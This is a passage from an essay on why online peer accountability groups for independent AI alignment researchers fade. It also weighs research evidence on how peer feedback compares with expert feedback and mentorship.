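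More than six did join. Twenty people voted on whether to leave Slack for another chat service, and 14 chose to stay. Callum McDougall set up a directory on a website for members, where people could describe what they were learning and what kind of accountability they wanted. He also made a table of the smaller groups. Anyone who wanted to join one had to check with its members first, since they might not want more people.

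He later added a note to the announcement saying that the group was no longer very active and that he considered the experiment mostly unsuccessful. The main reasons he gave were that members had no single shared focus and that he had designed the group and its features from the top down instead of letting them develop from what members did.

The first reason is the lack of a fixed topic. He had originally presented this as an advantage over existing groups, such as one for people working through a particular institute's reading list, because he expected everyone to be doing something slightly different. It made the group easy to join, but it may have left members with little to say to each other. For example, someone applying for jobs might have nothing to add when a stranger reports finishing two chapters on linear algebra.

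### The two groups he compared it with

McDougall contrasted his group with two others. One was the Open Source Mech Interp Slack, which centered on TransformerLens, a free software library for examining and changing what happens inside a language model. Neel Nanda wrote the library after he left the AI company Anthropic, tried independent research and grew frustrated with the available tools.

The library is still being actively developed. In April, *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced the library's largest release so far. The TransformerLens user guide still invites users to the Slack to discuss substantial contributions and share their projects, and MATS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Hub* lists the Slack as a place to find research collaborators.

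The other group was the Slack for ARENA, a four-to-five-week course, also founded by McDougall, that teaches the engineering skills used in technical AI safety. ARENA has run the course eight times and scheduled the ninth for 5 October to 6 November 2026. The eighth had 26 in-person participants, and ARENA reported that they rated their enjoyment at 8.8 out of 10. Other organisers also use the material, including TARA, which runs a 14-week part-time programme in Asian and Pacific cities, and a student and alumni group in Taipei, which runs workshops.

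The library and the course that people gathered around are both thriving four years after McDougall's group began. This is only indirect evidence about the chat groups, because a library can have thousands of users who never speak to each other, and a course can run well even if nobody posts in its Slack between cohorts.

A shared tool or course would plausibly help a group last because members come to get help with their own work, which also keeps the group going. A researcher whose code crashes wants an answer that afternoon, whatever her mood, and the person who answers may need help the next week. In a pure accountability group, the main reason to come is to be held accountable, and members are least likely to want that when they have done nothing for two weeks.

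Forecasting Dojo fits this explanation. Of the groups that the directory *In-person AI safety communities* lists as active, it is the most similar to McDougall's. It is a peer accountability community with weekly video calls, but its members are all trying to get better at forecasting and can do the same exercises.

The AI Alignment Slack fits this pattern less well. Its channels range from general topics to local groups, and *In-person AI safety communities* describes it as "very active" and the biggest real-time online community of people interested in AI safety. A group that size can probably do without a single focus, because each channel needs only a few regulars. McDougall, by contrast, had about twenty people to spread across textbooks, job applications and projects.

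His second reason is harder to accept. ARENA's organisers select the participants and set the curriculum and dates, which is very top-down, whereas McDougall asked his members for suggestions and let them vote on the platform. He may have meant that he built profiles, subgroups and a reporting schedule before anyone had shown a need for them. The Air Force Academy's experiment suggests one way this can go wrong, since students there seem to have formed their own circles inside the squadrons researchers had designed for them.

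A much larger study suggests that subgroups are valuable when they do take hold. *Sustainable Online Communities Exhibit Distinct Hierarchical Structures Across Scales of Size* (2018) analysed 10,122 online communities and found that the way smaller circles fitted inside larger ones was enough to forecast survival up to ten years ahead. Those circles formed through people's own interactions, so the study doesn't show that an organiser can create them with a sign-up table.

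McDougall founded ARENA and wrote the tutorials that TransformerLens recommends to beginners, so he was comparing his failure with two successes he happened to know well. The groups differed from his in several other ways that could explain the result.

### Size and commitment

According to *Emergence of online communities* (2017), earlier research on what keeps groups going ranks the number of committed members first. A group with 20 names on its list may have only four such members. By that measure, McDougall's group may have had too few committed members, even though it seemed too big.

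It also asked very little of its members. This is normal for online groups, on the assumption that any demand will drive people away.

In *Commit*, Popowski, Zhang and Bernstein (2024) tested the opposite approach with a chat app that showed people a group's discussion only after they promised to post at least once during the next few days. When that period ended, they had to promise again to stay in. The researchers randomly assigned groups, totalling 57 participants, to this app or to a version that let everyone read without promising anything and sent the same number of reminders. By the third week, 87% of the people who had to recommit were still active, compared with 19% of the others. The typical member who had to recommit had also sent twice as many messages.

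The app didn't punish people who broke their promise or tell anyone about it. In interviews, participants said the promises made it less risky to start a conversation, because they knew everyone else had also agreed to talk. Posting first in an accountability group that has been silent for three weeks is awkward in the same way.

The result is striking, but the experiment was small and lasted only three weeks. Being "active" also meant little more than doing what the app asked, since a single message was enough to keep the promise. A fortnightly research report takes more effort than a chat message, and members have to keep writing them for much longer. Still, the experiment suggests that people running struggling groups should consider asking members to opt in again every month or two, even if half of them don't.

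A better-known reason to keep accountability groups small is social loafing: people often put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. Popowski and colleagues cite research showing that people can instead work harder when they feel the group needs them specifically and others can see what they contribute. Both conditions hold in a pair, but in a Slack group of twenty, a missing update is easy to mistake for an ordinary quiet week.

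### Dependence on one organiser

The invite links to McDougall's group kept expiring. People who wanted to join reported the problem in the post's comments at least five times, and McDougall had to replace the link himself. He joked that he should set a repeating reminder. The fix took two minutes, but until he made it, nobody could join by the advertised route.

McDougall also became much busier. According to his forum profile, he founded ARENA, spent about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team and then went to work at Google DeepMind. He doesn't give this as a reason for the group's decline, and the group may already have been fading. But an accountability group with one organiser is always at risk of losing that person to a job, especially if they are a strong candidate.

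A student who ran Oxford's AI safety group for a year described the same weakness. The student was already busy and not very excited about the role, but took it mainly because nobody else seemed willing to. The group had recruited technically able people who liked research, so when it needed a new leader, its members were mostly disorganised and tended to see research as more interesting and higher-status than organising. The handover to the next leader went well, but the student put this down to luck and wished the group had started looking for successors a year earlier.

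The leader also ended up with much of the dull work. Other members happily ran projects they cared about, and some did this very well, but nobody wanted to put up posters, book rooms or write to the university. The leader felt awkward assigning these jobs to fellow students, so often did them alone. The leader later thought the group should have listed all the recurring tasks and divided them among members from the start.

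The same account also supports McDougall's point about focus. The student had tried to attract philosophers, economists, engineers and theoretical computer scientists at once, and thought the group did a mediocre job for many audiences instead of an excellent job for one.

TransformerLens shows how a handover can work. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer recounts that Joseph Bloom, who had been involved with the library, asked him whether he would like to become its primary maintainer. In Meyer's first month, the project accepted about 30 changes from around 20 people and cleared a backlog of contributions, some of which had waited a long time for a reply. When Meyer later needed to step back, Jonah Larson took over in February 2026. Larson was a former colleague whom Meyer had introduced to the library, and he had already been contributing for several months. Meyer was still around to help him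 finish the new version.

Each successor was personally invited, and the second had time to learn the work before taking over. A general appeal for volunteers might have found nobody. But TransformerLens had an advantage over most peer groups, because people are more willing to take over thousands of lines of useful code than a series of fortnightly calls.

A small accountability group has much less work to hand over, since four people can take turns sending the invitation and running the call. The simplest test of whether they share the work is for the founder to miss two meetings deliberately. If the others don't meet, the group has only one organiser, even if its members say they share the work.

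### Members who leave for jobs

People who join a group to get into AI safety may no longer need it once they succeed, because they then have colleagues and a manager. They also have less free time. McDougall's group was unusually likely to lose members this way because it was aimed at people who weren't yet working in the field.

TARA's figures give a rough idea of how quickly groups could lose members who find positions. The organisers tracked 15 graduates from 2025, and nine found a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. If members of a peer group found positions at the same rate, with a constant chance each month, and all left when they did, about 7% of the remaining members would leave each month. Fifteen people is a small sample, and graduates of a selective programme probably find positions faster than the average member of an open Slack group. Some members would also stay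 in touch with their group after finding a position, while others would leave for different reasons, such as losing interest or running out of savings.

The next table illustrates how this kind of turnover would affect small groups if each member had an 8% chance of leaving in any month, members who stayed attended 80% of meetings, and nobody new joined. Both percentages are invented.

| | Two members | Four members | Six members |
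|---|---|---|---|
| Average time until the first departure | 6.5 months | 3.5 months | 2.5 months |
| Average number left after a year | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Chance that at least two are left after a year | 14% | 47% | 71% |
| Chance that at least three attend a full group's meeting | not possible | 82% | 98% |

If each member of a group of four has an 8% chance of leaving in a given month, the chance that nobody leaves that month is 0.92⁴, or about 72%. The chance of losing at least one person is therefore about 28%, so the first departure comes after roughly 3.5 months on average (1/0.28). Each member has about a 37% chance (0.92¹²) of still being there after a year, which leaves about 1.5 of the original four on average.

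A larger group loses its first member sooner, but it can more easily continue without them. If four people meet every week, they should expect fewer than three to turn up about nine times a year, even if nobody leaves. With six people, this would happen about once. Larger groups need longer meetings, since giving everyone 15 minutes takes an hour with four members and an hour and a half with six. Work that needs everybody is also harder to schedule, because a group of four would have full attendance at 41% of meetings and a group of six at only 26%.

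To replace members who leave at this rate, a group of four needs to recruit about one person every three months. Many groups probably recruit only at the start, when the organiser is enthusiastic, and then seem to collapse for no particular reason around the end of the first year. Departures at this rate would be enough to cause that, even if nobody had done anything wrong.

In practice, departures also cluster. When one of four members leaves, the calls become less useful to the other three, who may then leave too. Several members may also start fellowships in the same month. The table assumes that members leave independently, so it probably underestimates how often a group loses two or three at once.

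### Should a group replace people who leave?

A new member keeps the numbers up but has to learn what everyone is working on. In *Quantifying social group evolution*, Palla, Barabási and Vicsek (2007) found that whether new members help a group last may depend on the group's size. They traced groups in records of papers that more than 30,000 physicists wrote together over almost 12 years, and in a year of calls between more than 4 million mobile phone customers.

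One measure of how much a group has changed is the number of people who belonged to it at both of two moments, divided by the number who belonged at either. If a group of four replaces one member, three people belong at both moments and five at either, so the score is 0.6. A group of twenty that replaces one member scores about 0.9.

Small groups lasted longest when their membership hardly changed, while large groups lasted longest when it kept changing. One small group of co-authors survived for 52 months around a core of three people, while another with high turnover lasted nine months. Palla and colleagues suggest that a few strong relationships hold a small group together, whereas a large group can continue after every member has been replaced, as a school does.

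The method could explain some of the pattern for small groups, since a trio that replaces two people may no longer be recognisable as the same group. The study also doesn't show whether turnover ended small groups or people were leaving groups that were already failing. But physicists writing papers together are fairly similar to people working on a joint alignment project, much more so than most subjects of research on online communities.

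Their distinction helps explain how ARENA continues. Each cohort is a small group whose members stay together for a few weeks, and the course then replaces all of them with a new cohort. An open-ended accountability group relies on a few people knowing each other's work, but because it is meant to continue indefinitely, it also has to keep bringing in strangers.

It also matters which people leave. *Exploring the Relationship between Membership Turnover and Productivity in Online Communities* (Qin, Salter-Townshend and Cunningham, 2014) studied 891 WikiProjects, teams of volunteers who maintain Wikipedia's articles on a subject. Departures reduced what projects achieved. When Qin and colleagues gave more weight to the loss of well-connected members, they found that projects with moderate losses did worse than those with small or large losses. Perhaps a project that loses nearly all its central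 people has to reorganise, while one that loses a few continues in a weakened state. Few projects were doing well by either measure.

Palla and colleagues also found that people with more of their ties outside a group were more likely to leave it, but that groups of co-authors lasted longest with a moderate amount of outside collaboration. A peer group therefore has little reason to worry if its members also work with other people. It has more reason to worry about a member whose only remaining contact with the group is the fortnightly update.

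A fixed term avoids much of the problem. On the assumptions in the table, a group of four that runs for three months ends with about three members, enough to finish a reading list or give each other a last round of comments. Those who want to continue can then form a new group and invite replacements. People may also be more willing to commit to 12 weeks than to join a group with no end date. The good attendance at the AGI Safety Fundamentals course may be partly due to its short length, though it also had facilitators.

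### The groups nobody hears about

Anyone comparing successful and unsuccessful peer groups has to rely mainly on groups that left some record. McDougall edited his announcement, but many organisers would have let the Slack go quiet and said nothing. Pairs have even less reason to announce that they have stopped calling each other.

The directory has a related problem. It labels each group "very active", "active", "semi-active" or "inactive", and in the version updated on 30 March 2026, at least seven of the more than 150 groups were inactive. These figures probably make survival look more common than it is, because the directory leaves out groups that stopped before anyone added them. A private group of four may also never want to be added. The labels are only as accurate as the latest check, and Bryce Robertson, who helps maintain AISafety.com, has written that until recently the team had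 mostly maintained its lists ad hoc.

An earlier list, plex's *A living document of AI safety communities*, had the same difficulties. plex reported moving an inactive project to the bottom, where fewer readers would see it. According to another note, one community's invitation link broke every month. Readers can't tell whether a group is active just from whether its link works, since a link can expire while the group continues, or still open a chat where nobody has written for a year.

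Social media data give a better idea of how many groups stop early, because platforms record every group created. Popowski and colleagues cite studies in which about a third of new WeChat groups stopped within their first few days, and fewer than half of Facebook groups were still active after three months. Many of those groups had a trivial purpose, such as arranging a dinner, and some stopped because they had served it. People looking for a research partner are more serious. Even so, an organiser whose group has lasted six months has probably done better than the directory's labels suggest.

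Copying the accountability groups that lasted is also risky, because nobody has the records to compare them with the ones that failed. If most of the failed groups also had a shared topic, having one wouldn't explain much about why the others lasted.

### When stopping counts as success

*Creating a Discord server for mechanistic interpretability* describes a chat server whose founder would consider it a success if it led to some projects that wouldn't have happened otherwise, even if the server then died and the teams moved to private chats. Many people wanted to work on interpretability projects but couldn't get into a training programme that offered them, so the founder invited them to form their own teams and offered to lead one. The founder had no particular wish to stay in charge and encouraged better organisers to take over.

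The server probably survived, since the directory lists a Mech Interp Discord with project check-ins and reading groups as very active. The founder's test is still a good one because it measures what members did as a result of the group, and a server could stay busy for years without passing it.

By that test, a pair that stops after five months because one partner has joined a research team has succeeded, at least for that partner. The other partner may be worse off than before. A good ending would include introducing the remaining partner to someone else looking for a partner, or inviting them to stay in touch with the new team. Three people who finish a paper and share no further question can also stop without regret. Möhn's writing group, which ended around the time he left the field, is harder to judge.

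A group that stops has failed if its members still need what it offered and can't get it elsewhere. A group can also last only because everyone keeps coming out of politeness. Four people who each spend an hour a week on calls that none finds useful lose about 200 hours of work a year in total, and each may assume that the others would be disappointed if they stopped.

At its first meeting, a group can agree on an end date, perhaps three months away, and on what members hope to have done by then. The group ends on that date unless people choose to renew it, so nobody has to propose closing it. Anyone can leave without explaining why, much as members of Popowski's groups could let a promise lapse.

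If a group closes, one of its members could publish a few sentences about how long it lasted, how many people were still coming and why it ended. McDougall's explanation was less than a hundred words long.

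## How does peer advice compare with expert advice where it has been measured?

A researcher choosing between a weekly call with peers and an occasional half-hour with a senior researcher would want to know whether the peers' advice is worse, and by how much. Education researchers have tested this directly by giving some students comments from classmates and others comments from an expert. Economists have studied it indirectly, by looking at scientists who suddenly lost eminent colleagues.

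### Peer assessment in classrooms

In peer assessment, students mark or comment on one another's work. In 2020, Double, McGrane and Hopfenbeck pooled 54 studies of the practice, from primary school to university. Each study compared the later performance of students who took part with that of students who didn't. Clearing House Unterricht's *When students assess each other* (2023) lists the average advantage of peer assessment over each alternative, in standard deviations.

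| Alternative | Studies | Advantage of peer assessment |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment | 23 | 0.31 |
| Assessment by a teacher | 31 | 0.27 |
| Self-assessment | 10 | 0.23 (could be chance) |

If scores follow a bell curve, the typical student in peer assessment did better than about 61% of students whose work a teacher assessed. This advantage is surprising, since a teacher knows more about the subject and often marks the final work too.

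This doesn't mean that classmates gave better advice. In most of the studies, students in peer assessment also gave comments, and people can learn from reviewing, so they might have come out ahead even if the comments they received were worse than a teacher's. Researchers also usually assigned whole classes to one method or the other, so a class with an unusually good teacher could make its method look better than it was.

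The students who assessed each other also still had a teacher who taught the subject and set the task, and most of the studies gave them a scoring guide. Even the "no assessment" groups often had ordinary lessons, which probably included some comments from the teacher. The studies therefore show what peers add to a class led by an expert, whereas a group of independent alignment researchers usually has no such person.

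The comparison with self-assessment rests on only ten studies, so the result is uncertain, but some of the benefit of peer assessment may come from checking work against a list of criteria. A researcher can check her own plan this way before she asks anyone else to read it.

University writing is a little closer to research. *The impact of formative peer feedback on higher education students' academic writing* pooled 24 studies and found that students who took part in peer feedback improved their writing by 0.91 standard deviations more than students who got no feedback, and by 0.33 more than students who assessed themselves. An earlier version, *Peer feedback on academic writing*, compared peers with teachers. It estimated an advantage of 0.46 for peers, but the plausible range ran from 0.44 in favour of teachers to 1.36 in favour of peers. With a range that wide, "we can't tell" would be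 a fairer summary than the paper's conclusion that peers were about as effective as teachers.

### Six classmates against one expert

A summer class in research methods at the University of Pittsburgh provides a cleaner test. *Scaffolded writing and rewriting in the discipline* (Cho and Schunn, 2007) describes how 28 students each wrote a paper on how people learn science outside school, then revised it after reading comments. Cho and Schunn's online system, modelled on journal peer review, sent each draft anonymously to six classmates. An expert also reviewed all 28 drafts. She had a doctorate in the subject and had taught similar courses for eight years, but she didn't teach this class.

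Each draft therefore had seven reviews, and Cho and Schunn controlled which ones its author saw. They grouped students with similar scores on a writing test, then randomly assigned each student to see comments from the expert, from all six classmates, or from only the classmate whose ratings had been most accurate. No student knew whether the comments they saw came from a student or an expert. The expert then rated the revised drafts on the same seven-point scale as before, without knowing which comments each author had read.

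| Comments the author saw | Average change in the expert's rating |
|---|---|
| Six classmates | +0.85 |
| One classmate | +0.17 |
| The expert | −0.89 |

Every student had reviewed six drafts, so anything they learned from reviewing should have helped all three groups about equally. The differences between groups should therefore come from the comments they received, an effect most of the pooled studies couldn't isolate. The expert also judged the drafts, so she might have been expected to prefer those that followed her own advice.

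Still, the groups had only nine or ten students each, and each average could easily be off by nearly a point in either direction. Only the gap between six classmates and the expert was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that six classmates are better than one, or that one classmate is better than an expert. Cho and Schunn also warn that the expert may have marked the final drafts more strictly than the first ones, so her students may not have got worse. But stricter marking would have lowered all three averages, so it wouldn't explain the gaps between them.

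The expert may have relied on knowledge the students didn't have, which would have made her comments hard for them to use. Cho and Schunn cite earlier research in which students misread their instructors' comments, sometimes even after meeting to discuss them. Students in this class couldn't meet with their reviewers, because the reviews were anonymous and written. A senior researcher on a call can at least notice when the other person seems confused.

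The number of comments may matter too. *Commenting on Writing* (Cho, Schunn and Charney, 2006) analyzed the comments from the same class and found that the expert made almost twice as many separate points per draft as a student reviewer. Six students together would have made about three times as many points as she did. Some of those points were surely repeats, but an author who has dismissed a complaint from one reviewer may take it seriously when three make it.

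These students were revising a short paper on a topic the instructor had chosen, after two assigned readings. An independent alignment researcher may spend months on a question she chose herself, and writing it up better won't help much if the question was poor.

### What the comments were about

Cho and colleagues sorted the comments by type and subject. The reviewers had to consider how well the prose flowed, how well the evidence supported the argument, and whether the paper offered any new insight. The expert made about three times as many specific suggestions as the undergraduates, and the gap was largest for suggestions about the argument. The undergraduates' specific suggestions were mostly about prose. They also praised the drafts almost 70% more often than the expert did.

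Cho and colleagues concluded that, if specific suggestions are the best kind of feedback, students' comments are moderately valid where the reviewer needs little knowledge of the subject and much less valid where the reviewer needs a lot. But they inferred this from the type of comment, without checking whether each suggestion was correct.

The study also included a graduate psychology class, whose 23 students are probably more like independent researchers than the undergraduates are. The graduate students criticised more than the undergraduates or the expert, but made relatively few specific suggestions. Perhaps they assumed that other graduate students wouldn't need detailed help, or didn't know what to suggest. Someone who joins a critique group for advice could likewise come away with a list of problems and little idea of how to fix them.

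Student authors didn't rate the expert's comments as significantly more helpful than their classmates', although only nine of the reviews they rated came from the expert. Such ratings may also be a poor measure of how much a review helps. In a larger class of 88 undergraduates, authors gave higher helpfulness ratings to reviews with more praise, and lower ratings to reviews that criticised the argument or the insight without suggesting a change. Peer groups that ask members how useful the last session was risk rewarding praise and discouraging that kind of criticism in the same way.

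*A validation study of students' end comments* (Patchan, Charney and Schunn, 2009) complicates the idea that peers comment on style and experts on substance. It used 24 essays from a large course on US history since 1865, each reviewed by about six classmates. Patchan and colleagues then paid the course's history professor and a university writing instructor to review the same drafts, and sorted more than 1,400 comments by type.

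Overall, the students' comments resembled the instructors'. The students' mix of comment types was slightly closer to each instructor's than the instructors' mixes were to each other. The professor typically described the problem but suggested a solution only about half the time, while the writing instructor nearly always suggested a solution and often didn't state the problem. Students described problems and suggested solutions about equally often.

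But when they named a problem, both instructors were twice as likely as the students to name a substantive one, such as a claim that the historical facts didn't support. The writing instructor did so even though she wasn't a historian and the students were taking the course when they wrote their reviews. Patchan and colleagues suggest that students may not have felt entitled to question the history, or that the writing instructor was better at spotting contradictions within an essay.

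If either explanation is right, peers could learn to comment on substance without first becoming experts. Patchan and colleagues recommend training students to do so. An alignment group could ask every reader to name the claim they trust least, so that hesitant members feel free to question it. Readers could still miss relevant facts that aren't in the plan, as the three peers missed two existing papers when they criticised the sycophancy experiment.

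### Why more readers help with clarity

Several readers can make up for the weaknesses of each one, provided that their mistakes differ. Cho and Schunn show this with a standard formula for reliability. A reliability of 1 means that reviewers' scores reflect only consistent differences between the papers, and a reliability of 0 means that they reflect only the reviewers' own quirks. If one reviewer's score has reliability *r*, the average of *n* reviewers' scores has reliability

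*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If one reviewer's ratings have a reliability of *r* = 0.6, the average of three reviewers' ratings has a reliability of about 0.82, and the average of six has 0.9. One student's harshness or bad mood matters less when five others have read the same paper. Cho, Schunn and Wilson (2006) point out that students may also be able to read more carefully than a teacher with a whole class to mark, because each student has only a few papers to assess.

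Reliability can be high even when the average score is wrong. If six newcomers share a blind spot, their scores will agree closely, and the formula will give a high reliability.

Much the same applies to finding particular faults. The next table shows the chance that at least one of six readers notices a fault, assuming each has the same chance of noticing it and reads independently. The percentages in the first column are invented.

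| Chance that one reader notices | Chance that at least one of six notices |
|---|---|
| 40% | 95% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 2% | 11% |

A confusing paragraph belongs near the top of the table because any reader who gets lost in it has found the fault and needs no expertise to report it. Six such readers can easily do better than one expert, who may understand the paragraph only because she already knows what the writer means.

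A badly chosen problem is probably among the flaws that peers are least likely to notice, because a reader usually has to know the field to recognise one. If an expert has an 80% chance of noticing it and each peer has a 2% chance, the author would need about 80 peers to match one expert. The real number would be higher, because peers often share blind spots.

A group can improve its odds by including people who have read different things. But instructors set the topics in the classroom experiments, so the results are evidence about improving assigned work and provide no direct evidence about choosing problems.

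### When doctoral students lost their professors

For evidence on longer research projects, economists have studied the dismissal of researchers from German universities under the Nazis. A 1933 law removed people from public posts, including university posts, if the government considered them "non-Aryan" or politically unreliable. Having one Jewish grandparent was enough to be dismissed. *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (Onozuka, 2012), a Japanese review of research on the dismissals, reports that 13% to 18% of researchers at German universities lost their posts within about a year. Those dismissed had stronger research records than average, and several had won Nobel prizes. Some departments lost more than half of their scholars, while others at the same university lost none.

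It's normally hard to tell how much a good professor helps, because promising students seek out good professors and might have done well with anyone. The dismissals changed the quality of a department for reasons unrelated to how promising its students were.

Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used the expulsion of professors in Nazi Germany to study doctoral students in mathematics. He estimated that when the quality of a department's professors was one standard deviation higher, a student was 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal, 10 points more likely to become a full professor, and 16 points more likely to have their work cited at all. The student also received 6.3 more citations over a lifetime. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), students whose supervisors had been highly cited suffered the most damage to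 their careers.

These are large effects, and they concern young researchers who were learning to do original work, which makes them more relevant to alignment than results from course essays. But they reflect everything a strong department offers, not only advice. An eminent mathematician could steer a student towards a good problem and find the hole in a proof, but could also write a letter that got the student a job. If the letter accounted for most of the effect, better advice from somebody unknown wouldn't replace it. Some students may also have suffered simply because they lost their supervisor in the middle of a thesis.

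The students who lost eminent professors usually still had other professors, and Waldinger didn't test whether fellow students could make up for the loss. Mathematics in the 1930s also had a long-established body of knowledge and fairly clear standards for a correct proof. Alignment is a younger field whose senior researchers disagree more about which problems matter, so their endorsement of a problem may be less reliable.

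### When established scientists lost colleagues

Waldinger later asked whether the dismissals had also harmed the professors who stayed. *Peer effects in science*, an early version of that work, covers all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. If able colleagues nearby make people more productive, the professors who stayed in the worst-hit departments should have published less or had less influence.

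Waldinger's 2012 article reports that even very eminent scientists had no detectable effect on the output of colleagues in the same department. Another version of the work, *Peer Effects in Science*, adds that professors' output did depend strongly on the quality of their co-authors. In that version, he explains the contrast with doctoral students by arguing that young researchers don't yet have a professional network outside their own university, so they depend much more on the people around them.

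The finding about professors may be only weak evidence against peer groups, even though the professors were roughly one another's peers. It concerns scientists who happened to work in the same department, and nobody had asked them to read each other's drafts every week. The Air Force Academy's cadets also shared a building but had not necessarily chosen one another as study partners. A peer group whose members work on each other's problems is more like co-authorship, although most groups fall somewhere between that and sharing a workplace.

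In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) followed the co-authors of 112 eminent scientists who had died early and unexpectedly. After the death, the co-authors' output, weighted by publication quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and never fully recovered.

According to an early MIT News account of the research, collaborations under way when the scientist died didn't suffer, and the decline appeared only several years later, which suggests that the disruption of unfinished projects didn't cause it. UC San Diego reported that collaborators whose interests overlapped most with the dead scientist's lost the most. In their final analysis, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that a star's influence depended more on closeness of ideas than on physical or social closeness. The survivors seem to have lost a source of ideas, a loss that would take a few years to show up in their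 publications.

For a peer group, this makes a shared topic more valuable than a shared city. It also suggests that people can benefit from an eminent collaborator long after they have learned to do research. But a loss of 5% to 8% is modest, equivalent to writing 18 or 19 papers instead of 20 of equal quality. These collaborators were already publishing scientists with other colleagues, so we can't infer from the figure what a beginner loses by never having had a senior collaborator. We also can't infer how much of the loss an ordinary peer could make up.

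Senior researchers may also discourage work that the field needs. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, a later study by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, found that after eminent life scientists died early, their collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published markedly more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader while that person is alive.

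A senior researcher who calls a plan unpromising may be right about what the field values now but wrong about what it will value in ten years. Peers with less invested in the current approach might judge an unusual idea more fairly, but they might also fail to notice that somebody has already tried it. The study measures what happens to whole fields, and most outsiders with an unusual idea probably don't transform their field.

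### Why the results conflict

Students in Pittsburgh revised their papers more successfully after reading comments from six classmates than after reading an expert's comments. But in Germany, students who lost their best professors had worse careers. These results can both be true because commenting on a paper is a very different job from being a student's professor.

The Pittsburgh expert wrote one set of comments for a student she didn't know, who couldn't reply and had a week to revise. Her deeper knowledge could help only if the student understood it straight away. A doctoral supervisor can explain a point again a month later, and can stop a student from starting on a hopeless problem. A senior alignment researcher who reads one plan and sends back four lines is closer to the Pittsburgh expert, so a junior researcher shouldn't expect the benefits of a doctoral supervisor from a single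 exchange.

The outcomes also differ. A rating of a revised draft measures the writing soon after the advice, and clearer prose and a tidier argument count for a lot. Publications, citations and professorships take years and depend heavily on picking a problem that other people care about. They also depend on who will vouch for the work, so they measure its quality imperfectly.

The studies of established scientists are easier to reconcile, because in both, scientists depended on the people who worked with them directly. Professors in Germany did no worse after losing nearby colleagues, but they did worse after losing co-authors, as did the collaborators of the 112 scientists who died.

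Expert knowledge also seems to matter most when people need to know something they can't find in the work in front of them. In the classroom, reviewers with more training commented more on substance, while students could judge the prose nearly as well by themselves. In German mathematics, people with the fewest contacts who could tell them what they didn't know depended most on a strong department. Independent alignment researchers vary a great deal in how many such contacts they have. Someone who left a research team last year may still have former colleagues to ask, while someone who has just finished an introductory course may know nobody who has published in the area.

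## Can peers replace senior feedback in alignment research?

Peers are clearly worth having for a researcher who knows nobody with a publication record, because the alternative may be no advice at all. It's harder to say whether a researcher with a good peer group still needs a senior researcher, and for what.

### The case for relying on peers

Senior researchers don't have enough time to mentor everyone who wants it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of recent writing on hiring in the field, predicts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, and describes a shortage of experienced researchers to mentor them. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal Research, which runs one in London, accepts about 3% and estimates that similar programmes accept between 1% and 5%. People apply to several programmes, so more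 than 3% of them get in somewhere, but many must still end up without a mentor.

Researchers who get into MATS may have plenty of help. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a cohort of 120 fellows with 100 mentors. According to someone from MATS, the programme accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Some of the rejected applicants could probably help independent researchers if they could find each other.

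Mentoring a newcomer can also require much more from a senior researcher than the scheduled hour. In a forum discussion about starting an alignment study group, one commenter explained that newcomers need a lot of background before they can be useful. Providing it takes several long conversations over a few weeks, or a project together. If the newcomer then can't work without prompting, the mentor has taken on an obligation rather than gained an ally. Mentoring is less of a burden for peers, because they need the same background themselves and learn some of it by explaining it.

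The commenter was describing newcomers whom nobody had vetted. A MATS mentor expected an hour of mentoring at MATS to produce more research than an hour spent setting prize problems and judging the solutions. So mentoring can be worth the time when somebody has already selected the mentees. A peer group could do some of that selection. A member who has kept up written check-ins for six months and finished two small experiments is a less risky mentee for a senior researcher than a stranger with the same CV.

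Peers may also know the current tools better. Someone who spent last week getting a training library to run can explain which version works, while a senior researcher who mostly reads drafts may not have installed it. But the hiring managers and research leads whom MATS interviewed said that senior engineers used AI coding tools far more effectively, because they noticed when the generated code was badly designed, whereas junior engineers often accepted it uncritically. A peer who can get a tool working may therefore still miss errors in its output.

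In a young field, senior researchers also disagree about what is worth doing. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three aims that people call alignment: getting AI systems to do their tasks reliably, keeping them from worsening social problems, and preventing them from taking control away from people. It argues that progress on one aim can set back another. For example, reducing a language model's tendency to make things up makes it more reliable and limits misinformation, but someone worried about a takeover may object that it also makes the model more capable without making its goals any safer. Two senior researchers could therefore understand the same plan correctly and still reach opposite verdicts on it.

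Newcomers can run into this disagreement when they ask what to work on. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) had 53 experts rate areas from a list of 105. They rated how much each area would reduce severe harm and how far $10 million would advance it in two years. The highest-ranked areas were mostly practical, with a strong emphasis on testing for dangerous abilities and monitoring AI agents. The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long seminar on alignment theory in 2026, think the field already steers too many newcomers towards problems they can finish in a few months, and that it most needs philosophical groundwork. Someone planning a year of theory would get different advice from the surveyed experts and AFFINE's organisers.

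The survey can't settle the question. Its two-year horizon puts slow theoretical work at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, and the top-ranked area received only three ratings for importance and four for tractability.

Disagreement among senior researchers does not make peers better judges. When two senior researchers disagree about a plan, the author learns from their reasons what the plan depends on, while peers may not know the dispute exists. Senior researchers with opposite priorities can also agree on many useful points, such as whether a method has already failed or an experiment needs more computing power than the author can afford.

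Supervision can also hold people back. AFFINE's organisers think the usual mentor-mentee relationship discourages the initiative that foundational work needs. *Research Taste Exercises* (colah, 2021), by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, describes doctoral students who adjust their interests to what their adviser will accept and end up with compromises. Olah also quotes the researcher Christian Szegedy, who thought he had made most of his research errors by listening to respected mentors and had done most of his best work on ideas that everyone first dismissed. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since we rarely hear from people who ignored their mentors and got nowhere. He suspects that many doctoral students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start.

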